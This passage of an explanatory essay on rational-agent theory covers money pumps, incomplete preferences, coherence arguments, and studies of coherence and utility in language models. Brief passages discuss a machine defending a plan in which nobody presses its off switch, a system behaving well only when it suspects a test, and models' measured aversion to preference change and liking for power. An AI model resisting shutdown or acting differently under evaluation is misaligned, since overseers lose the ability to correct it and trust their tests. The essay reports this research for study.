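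Let A be the egg with the dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and can't rank B against either. It starts with A. We offer B in exchange, and it may accept, because it doesn't prefer A to B. We then offer to swap B for A-minus, and it may accept again. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

No utility function describes this agent. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, then u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A-minus), so u(A) = u(A-minus). But the agent prefers A to A-minus.

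Thornley's solution depends on the agent's freedom to refuse either swap. Under his rule, the agent never takes an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it must refuse A-minus, so it keeps B and loses nothing. The rule doesn't rank B above A-minus, so the agent's preferences are as incomplete as before. If we offer it only those two, and A was never available, it can still choose either.

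Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can take its later choices into account when making earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule would force it to act against its preferences only if X is worse than A, so the rule forbids it, and Y is worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so turning down A could only have led to something worse, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may still lose out, but Thornley would blame that on its ignorance, not its preferences.

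Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had already argued that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The fruit preferences break this rule, but the ones about the egg and the album don't, because the agent can't rank B and so there is no cycle.

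### Attempts to restore completeness

One online commenter tried to refute Thornley by constructing the missing theorem. The penny trades rule out circular preferences. The commenter argued that when an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, because the agent has no reason to object. The commenter concluded that the agent's preferences must be complete and transitive, and that the complete class theorem then shows it must act as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley replied that an agent following his rule does object to the swap that would cause a loss, so the argument doesn't establish completeness and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem needs completeness because its proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, and an agent with preferential gaps has no single utility function from which to calculate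 them.

The agent in Thornley's example prefers A to A-minus and could be extremely good at getting A. It therefore doesn't fit the commenter's suspicion that such an agent avoids exploitation only in the way a rock does, by not wanting anything.

A stronger objection, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents*, is that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so as a pair they can't rank it against the other two.

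Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so they keep what they have. If each promises in advance not to use his veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The amount of anchovy hasn't changed, and pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which suits them both. If the second offer comes twice as often as the first, David can promise to give up his veto only half the time, and pepperoni will still replace mushroom without changing the amount of anchovy. The pair then acts as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with similar gaps in its preferences would also want to commit to a complete ranking.

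Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto, which is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. His agent compares whole plans and rejects any plan that is worse than another on all of its rankings. In the pizza case, the pair can accept or refuse each of two offers, which gives four plans. Refusing both is worse for John and for David than accepting both, so the agent rules it out. It can still choose any of the other three, so its preferences remain incomplete. If the agent can't foresee later offers, it doesn't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

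He conceded that a designer or training process that does see ahead might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that the agent may have no reason to resist, because it already had no objection to any choice it would make afterwards. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build a machine that has no preference about when people shut it down. If the machine doesn't mind losing those gaps, it may later develop such a preference.

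Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's idea into a formal rule and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from dominated plans, even when the results of their choices are uncertain. He then considered whether repeated use of the rule would gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth argued in the comments on the paper that this happens at once, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts like an agent whose complete preferences favour that plan.

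Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. If we put it back at the start, it might walk to the water, and no single strict preference would explain both trips. Petersen allows that the range of options an agent is willing to choose can shrink when the agent meets options it had never considered, but he proves a limit on how much that range can shrink.

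This shows that a capable agent need not be a maximiser, but it is less reassuring about a machine that runs only once. Wentworth worries that such a machine might settle on a plan in which nobody presses its off switch and then defend that plan. Petersen agrees that preferential gaps alone would not prevent this, but points out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

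Even if a money pump exists for some pattern of preferences, an agent may keep that pattern. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before the risk of loss would lead an agent to change itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how many preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- It responds to the loss by becoming more consistent. It could instead decide that losing three pennies was fine, since it approved of every trade.
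- It is able to alter its own preferences.

AI Impacts therefore concludes only that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, possibly so little that it often makes no difference. This pressure would probably also make a system more effective at pursuing goals. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort starting and cancelling projects, and it would get further in some direction if it kept the same chief executive.

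Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the same argument and finds fault with each part. He points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks this axiom by refusing any risk of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of it, a 0.01% chance, or a chance a million times smaller. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends giving machines utilities of this kind, on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, as well as preferential gaps. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as a prediction of how advanced AI will behave.

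He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in very competitive markets. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about the flaw in its preferences, wants to exploit it and controls the goods involved. Anyone that determined could also use fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

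Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, and checking many preferences against one another takes a great deal of computing. An inconsistent AI might even have a reason to leave a successor's preferences inconsistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth these drawbacks. He still expects some pressure to avoid exploitation, mostly in situations that a system often meets or where people are likely to take advantage of it.

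*Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that the direction of the pressure depends on training. Coherence arguments assume that developers reward a system only for the outcomes it brings about. Developers could instead penalise certain actions whatever their results, which would not push the system to trade those actions off against good outcomes.

### Does everything maximise some utility function?

The opposite worry is that the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of everything and so tells us nothing. Take any behaviour at all and define utility over the whole history h of what happens:

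u(h) = 1 if the agent takes exactly the actions it in fact takes, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this function perfectly, as does a robot that lies on the floor twitching. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same observation, and Bales shows that even the clearest apparent violations of expected utility maximisation can be explained this way. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple seems to have circular preferences, but it may most want a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. In that case its preferences are not circular, and it paid for what it wanted.

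This is compatible with Thornley's argument that some capable agents are not maximisers, because the two claims use different definitions of an outcome. Expected utility theory rules out the cycle if the outcomes are pieces of fruit, but it rules out nothing if they are whole histories. Anyone using the theory to predict a machine's behaviour therefore has to specify which differences between outcomes the machine could care about, because the theory doesn't.

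Defenders of coherence arguments reply that we often know roughly what a system needs and what its actions use up. When a bacterium swims in search of food, for example, we know roughly how much food it needs and how much energy swimming uses, so we can identify a wasteful route and predict that evolution will have selected against it. This is a good answer for a system we can study, but it helps much less when all we know about a machine is that it is intelligent, which is the case Omohundro hoped to cover.

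The same problem affects the rational-agent account as a definition. If intelligence were closeness to maximising some utility function, no matter which, a rock would be perfectly intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this because their tests supply the reward. Outside such a test, an observer has to work out what a system is trying to achieve before judging how rational it is.

### An empirical claim in place of a theorem

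Bales's remedy is to constrain the utility functions, using evidence about how developers train AI or an argument that capable systems will have fairly simple goals. But he notes that knowing what kinds of goal a system is likely to have may then be more useful than the mathematics of expected utility. He suggests using several models of advanced AI, each of which captures something the others miss. These would include expected utility theory and a looser idea of goal-directed behaviour. Game theory could describe how AI systems deal with people, institutions and one another. He would also try predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science that treats the mind as a system for predicting what it will sense next.

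Even without the theorems, one might believe that intelligent systems, as they become more capable with experience and reflection, also tend to become more rational, in the sense of choosing actions for their consequences. The researcher David Krueger named this belief the convergent rationality thesis, and asks whether it is true in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. If it is, a developer who set out to build something other than an agent might end up with one anyway. One argument for the thesis is that, for a complicated enough task, the simplest solution that training can find may be a program that plans towards a goal.

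Krueger separates this thesis from the prediction that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents because such agents are useful. He thinks the incentive to build them is the larger source of danger. He admits that his thesis is still too vague to simply accept or reject. But a precise version could turn out to be false, unlike the conclusion of the coherence argument. Evidence that more capable systems pursue goals no more consistently than less capable ones would count against the thesis, and researchers have begun to measure this consistency in AI models.

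### What a capable system needs

To achieve difficult things, a system has to tell better results from worse ones in its task, predict the effects of its actions fairly well, and act on those predictions. It also has to avoid wasting resources in situations it often meets. A trading program with circular preferences about the shares it trades every minute would soon go bankrupt, but it could have circular preferences about fruit without losing money, because it doesn't trade fruit.

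The arguments so far give no good reason to think that a capable system also needs a complete ranking of all possible outcomes, or a willingness to trade any outcome against any other at some odds. The case for independence is weak too. The money pump for it relies on completeness, and people who break the axiom in Allais's problem can still run companies and governments. A capable system may not even need goals that stay the same over time. Krueger imagines an AI that plans for the next million years and ignores everything after that. If the million years always start from the present, its plans each day include a day it previously ignored, so its preferences are inconsistent over time, but it could still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

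A system that departs from the ideal in these ways isn't necessarily safe. Thornley's agent can't rank the egg against the album, but money would help it get either, so it has much the same reason as a maximiser to acquire resources. Bostrom's paperclip example depends more on maximisation, because an agent content to be 99% sure of its count would have no reason to keep checking.

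## Do more capable AI models behave more like rational agents?

Researchers can test Krueger's convergent rationality thesis on large language models. The two best-known studies seem to disagree. One found that the preferences of larger models fit a utility function better than those of smaller models. The other found that when models fail at long tasks, they tend to fail differently each time, which we would not expect from a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal.

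### The hot mess theory

The work on failures began with a blog post by the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

He tested it on the opinions of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and another six ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living things, institutions and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent by one group tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

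The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour and how well the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both, but a person with many changing interests could do well only on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of the crow's reasons. He called the survey a pilot experiment, and it is better evidence of how experts think about coherence than of how AI models behave.

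### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Statisticians normally use this formula to compare many copies of a model trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

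error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

A model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. Suppose two models each try 30 times to write a program that passes a single test. We count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure error as the average squared distance from 1.

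| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 30 attempts | 24 | 3 |
| Average result | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Error | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bias² | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The newer model has lower bias and lower variance, but its bias has fallen much further, so variance makes up more of the little error that remains. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it has to rise as the model improves. Over many tests, error-incoherence need not rise, because a model might improve by no longer making occasional mistakes while still failing the same few tests every time.

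### Longer reasoning and less consistent failures

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All of them write out some reasoning before they answer. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), where tests check each repair. Other questions were about safety, such as how the model would respond to the prospect of disconnection. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question, because their estimates of bias and variance stabilised at around that number.

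Error-incoherence was higher on all these tasks when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt. Safety questions without fixed answer options had no correct answer from which to calculate bias, so Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists varied. This variation also generally increased with the length of reasoning.

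Critics objected that models reason for longer on harder questions, where everyone makes more slips, so the result could be trivial. It is not entirely trivial, because a hard question can also lead a model to the same misconception every time. But Hägele and colleagues agreed that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, so they added a control. For each question, they split a model's attempts at the median amount of reasoning, or number of actions for software repairs, so that both halves contained the same questions. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning or actions.

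This control answers the objection that the long group contains harder questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. One critic suggested that a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any of them. The inconsistency would then come from the questions, and any model would show the same pattern. Uncertainty about the answer might also lead a model to reason for longer.

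Another of the study's experiments favours that last explanation. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made answers less consistent, we would expect error-incoherence to rise. They think the extra reasoning may give models more chance to notice and correct mistakes. When an attempt runs unusually long for its question, the length therefore seems more likely to be a sign of trouble than its cause.

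Averaging several answers helped more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and compared the groups. Variance was inversely proportional to the group size and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts, so error-incoherence fell. This works when a model can answer a question repeatedly, but it is much less practical when a model acts in the world, where it often can't undo an action and try again.

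### Are larger models more consistent?

Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias shrank with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

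Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the fall on easy questions. The calculation assumes the key has none. Where the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time is scored as consistently wrong, and such cases will make up a larger share of the measured error as the model makes fewer real mistakes.

A more serious problem affects the rise on hard questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), published in October, examined how the formula treats attempts that end in a single chosen answer. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, in which the "average" answer is almost entirely the most common one. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and q the share that give the correct one, then approximately

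bias² = (p − q) × L and variance = (1 − p) × L

where L is a constant. When the most common answer is correct, p equals q and the bias disappears. All the error on that question then counts as variance, whether the model was wrong in 1 attempt out of 30 or in 14. A larger model that gets the most common answer right on more questions can therefore look less coherent because it has improved.

With the original measure, the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models scored as more incoherent than the smallest. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* also tried four other measures, and on all four the largest model in every family was less incoherent than the smallest. Hägele and colleagues had checked their results with squared error and found similar trends, but incoherence measured that way also tends to rise as failures become rarer, as the two-model example shows. The evidence that size makes language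 models less consistent is therefore weak.

The finding about length is better supported. In the main multiple-choice results, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini gave a probability for each option, so they did not have to choose one answer, and the software results use squared error. The comparison of long and short attempts also holds accuracy roughly constant, so better performance can't explain the difference. But the study's leading models were those of summer 2025, and the pattern may not hold for models that developers have since trained to carry out much longer tasks.

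### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

The multiple-choice tests don't show whether a system learns what to aim for before it learns to pursue that aim reliably. Hägele and colleagues built a small experiment to find out. They used a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions, curved up to 50 times more steeply in some directions than in others. A simple program started from random points and took small steps of equal length towards the bottom, producing 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They trained language models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position.

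After training, each model had to reach the bottom from 4,096 new starting points by adding its predicted step to its position 2,048 times. The bias is how far the average end point lies from the bottom, and the variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as model size increased, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps.

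The experiment gives little reason to expect powerful systems to develop in the same way, with remaining failures that look more like accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal. Every path in the training data led to the bottom of the same bowl, so the models had no rival goal to learn. The smaller models ended up in the wrong place because they could not follow the path. Critics objected that this kind of bias is no evidence of what a capable system would try to do.

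### What error-incoherence does not measure

The same objection applies to the multiple-choice results. Bias on those questions may come from a common misconception about chemistry, which is a gap in capability, so a model could show a great deal of bias without having any goal of its own. Safety researchers worry more about propensity, meaning what a system tends to do without being told to.

Critics also objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, while a very accurate model whose rare mistakes are all random scores close to 1. Good poker players deliberately vary their play so that opponents can't predict it, and someone measuring run-to-run variation could mistake this for confusion. The study's controls don't address this objection, because it is about what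 the number means. The name "error-incoherence" helps a little, and Hägele and colleagues explain in their summary that they are measuring what errors look like, not how often they happen.

They reply to worries about deception that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would fail consistently, so its failures would show up as bias. This is true if the system pursues that goal during the test. But if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, researchers could measure only its honest mistakes, which might be quite random.

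Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. A model working on a long task may lose track of an instruction it read at the start. It may fail to check a fact it needs, such as whether a database it is about to delete is in use. Or it may take all the relevant facts into account and still make a bad choice. The critic proposed tests to help distinguish these causes. If repeating the instruction just before the decision fixes the problem, the model had lost track of it. If the model behaves well once someone prompts it to ask for more information, it had failed to look. The study did not include these tests, and Hägele and colleagues say that describing complex incoherent behaviour remains an open problem.

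Hägele and colleagues are more cautious about goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Part of a model's bias may come from a gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. The researchers believe their own tasks had no significant gap of this kind. They worry that such a gap would come to dominate where it exists, because a more capable model would follow its training more exactly, including the mistake.

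### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of them. For most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two options and combined the results to get the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

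To turn these probabilities into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), following a bell curve. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Two outcomes with equal averages give 50%, and the figure approaches 100% as the gap between them grows. Mazeika and colleagues chose the averages and spreads that best fitted some of a model's choices, then checked how well these predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

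Other signs of coherence also grew. The largest models had circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader who keeps paying to swap, in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would give 25%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Smaller models did so less often, though even the largest fell well short of perfect maximisation.

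Mazeika and colleagues also used a simple statistical tool to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity as it read a description of that outcome. The predictions were better for larger models. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions within pages of computer code.

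Their results match the rational-agent account less well where time is involved. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and worked out how quickly the value of money fell with delay. The more capable the model, the closer it came to hyperbolic discounting, which people also tend to show, where value drops steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way may take $1,000 today over $1,150 next month, but prefer $1,150 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If they still discount this way a year later, they will switch to the $1,000. An ideal agent with lasting preferences would avoid such reversals, so on this test the more capable models looked more like people and less like ideal agents.

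The findings on convergent instrumental goals are mixed. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own preferences would later reverse, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about preserving goals. Mazeika and colleagues say, however, that this does not show that current models actively resist change. Models moderately liked outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but larger models did not like them more. Most larger models strongly disliked gaining power by force.

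### How much do stated preferences prove?

One weakness of the method is that averaging over the order of the options hides a kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose each outcome half the time, so the formula will represent it as indifferent between them, although its choice depends on something irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues average because the order can influence an answer, but the fitted utilities then describe a model's choices with that influence removed.

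The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not answer that two outcomes were impossible to compare. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But an indecisive model may be indifferent, which is compatible with completeness, or it may have a preferential gap like the one between Thornley's egg and album.

A good fit also doesn't show where the preferences come from. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across companies, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. Most people would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth, and a model that had learned what people usually say would rank such outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues reply that the preferences have too much structure to be a collection of copied opinions. They found, for example,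 that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Fitted utilities can therefore reveal preferences that a simple question misses, but the experiments only asked for short answers, so they don't show that the model would act on those preferences in a long task.

### Why both findings can hold

Mazeika and colleagues measured preference coherence, the degree to which choices fit one consistent utility function. They treat variation between attempts as noise around an average and test whether the averages form a consistent ranking. Error-incoherence measures that variation, but only in cases where a model falls short of a target set by the tester.

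Suppose a model ranks outcomes X, Y and Z close together. It chooses X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time, and X over Z 95% of the time. A single set of utilities with equal spreads fits these figures almost exactly, so the model's preferences are coherent on average. But it still chooses Y over X 20% of the time, and if a tester had marked X as correct, all of this error would count as variance in the logarithmic version of error-incoherence.

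The tasks also differ in length. Choosing between two sentences takes one step, while repairing software can take dozens. An agent might know which result it prefers and still fail to achieve it, as someone can want to finish writing a book but never keep to a routine. So larger models may have more orderly preferences and still fail in more varied ways as tasks get longer, without any contradiction. For Krueger's thesis, this means that evidence of models' preferences becoming more rational doesn't yet show that their actions are too.

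### Effective capability

Varied failures would be reassuring if they made a system harmless, but a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility against his own theory. He proposed that the capability an agent brings to bear on an objective is roughly a product:

effective capability = total capability × share applied coherently

Suppose one system has a total capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 60. A later system has a total capability of 200 and applies only 40% of it coherently, so it wastes more of its capability but still has an effective capability of 80. Coherence would have to fall by half to cancel out a doubling of total capability. Similarly, humans often work against ourselves but still have far more influence over the future of gorillas than they have over ours.

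The formula is only a rough guide, because nobody has a scale of total capability on which 200 means twice as much as 100, and the rankings in Sohl-Dickstein's survey don't provide one. He thought researchers could and should measure effective capability by experiment. Legg and Hutter's score is close to such a measure, since it counts the reward an agent actually earns and ignores ability the agent fails to use. But safety researchers have good reason to measure the two factors separately. If a system does badly because it applies little of what it can do, a better way of organising its work might improve it quickly, without new training.

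Measures of goal-directedness are meant to isolate the second factor. The usual approach compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones for a given goal, but an agent can fall short either because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses its relevant capabilities towards a given goal. If a model finds 95% of the errors in a page when proofreading is its whole task, but only 60% when proofreading is one stage in producing a report, the difference suggests that it isn't fully applying its ability in the longer task. Psychologists use a similar idea when they time how long people keep trying to solve anagrams, some of which have no solution.

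Behaviour alone can still mislead, because an agent may reach a goal through a habit that works only in familiar conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by changing the agent's environment in controlled ways and giving it tasks with several goals, including intermediate ones. It also examines the model's internal activity. The tester chooses the goal in experiments like these, so a high score would show that a model can pursue a goal persistently, but not which goals it would pursue if left to itself.

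## What counts as intelligent when thinking costs time and memory?

An agent may miss the best available action because it lacks skill, because it fails to use the skill it has, or because it was right to stop looking when finding that action could have taken too long. The rational-agent account leaves out the third reason. Its ideal agent compares every option without using any time or memory, so any shortcut counts against a system. In the 1950s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that taking shortcuts can be rational.

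### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described a chooser with the information and computing power that people actually have. It starts with an aspiration level, the least it will accept. It then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon called this satisficing. The chooser raises its aspiration level if good options turn out to be common and lowers it if they are rare.

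In one of Simon's examples, a man selling his house is satisfied with any price of at least $15,000. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good can be reasonable because buyers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before he meets the next. Simon also worked out the seller's best possible policy, which is to accept an offer only if it is at least as much as he could expect to get by waiting and choosing well afterwards.

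Suppose he receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. On the third day he can expect $15,000, so on the second he should accept $15,000 or more. That makes waiting on the first day worth $16,000, so on that day he should accept only $18,000. This optimal policy earns him $16,667 on average. A satisficer who accepts $15,000 or more on the first two days, and anything on the third, averages $16,333. That is only 2% less, and he doesn't need to know the probability of every offer on every later day, which the optimal policy requires. But he does need a sensible aspiration level. If he were satisfied with $12,000, he would take the first offer and average $15,000.

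The savings can be much larger in chess. Simon estimated that a position in the middle of a game has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next eight moves by each player. When he looked for any move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of two positions.

Satisficing also works without a single scale of value. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, then take the first job that meets all three. They never have to decide how much salary would make up for bad weather, so their preferences can have gaps like those of Thornley's agent, which couldn't rank the egg against the album. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalled two officials who jointly ran Milwaukee's playgrounds. They agreed about the aims but argued constantly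 over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon had learned from economics textbooks to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but the officials had no way to measure that.

### Four standards of rationality

Satisficing describes many real decision-makers, but it doesn't specify which kind an engineer should build. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard that does, and compared four candidates.

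The ideal agent in the rational-agent account is perfectly rational, which means it maximises expected utility at every moment. But working out the best action takes time, and the situation may have changed before the agent finishes. Russell and Subramanian therefore conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments.

An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would meet this standard, even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

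Metalevel rationality also covers the choice of what to think about. A chess program with metalevel rationality would use the time allowed for a move to examine exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best choice. But deciding which lines to examine also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

Bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian prefer, applies to the whole program and not to single actions or thoughts. The program l* is bounded optimal for a machine M in a set of environments E if

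V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run

where V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all policies, including those no machine could carry out in time. A bounded-optimal agent has the best policy that its own machine can produce. Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs and one of them must score at least as high as the rest. Unlike Hutter's AIXItl, which needs far more computing time than the programs it outranks, a bounded-optimal program gets the same machine as its competitors.

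Someone still has to find the program, and a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different ones. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. They have moved the hard calculation from the agent to its designer, who has more time. The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities or contain any description of its goal, because the designer uses the utility function to choose the program.

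### The best program for a deadline

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. A quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, a medium rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a slow rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The agent can run several rules in turn, and at the deadline it acts on the best one it has finished. If it has finished none, it earns nothing.

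| Program | Deadline at 4 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline at random within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick rule, then medium rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column assumes that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the 10 seconds. The program in the bottom row finishes the quick rule after 2 seconds and the medium rule after 7. It has a 50% chance of earning 0.2 and a 30% chance of earning 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the slow rule at the end would make no difference, because the agent would not finish it until 14 seconds.

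When the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the best single rule that it can finish in time. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of rules can do better than any single rule, though in this small example it only ties with the medium rule. Russell and Subramanian found that a sequence did better in a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave the sorter 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with the slower ones more accurate. At about six letters a minute, where both approaches performed best, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

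### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets this standard if there is some number k for which

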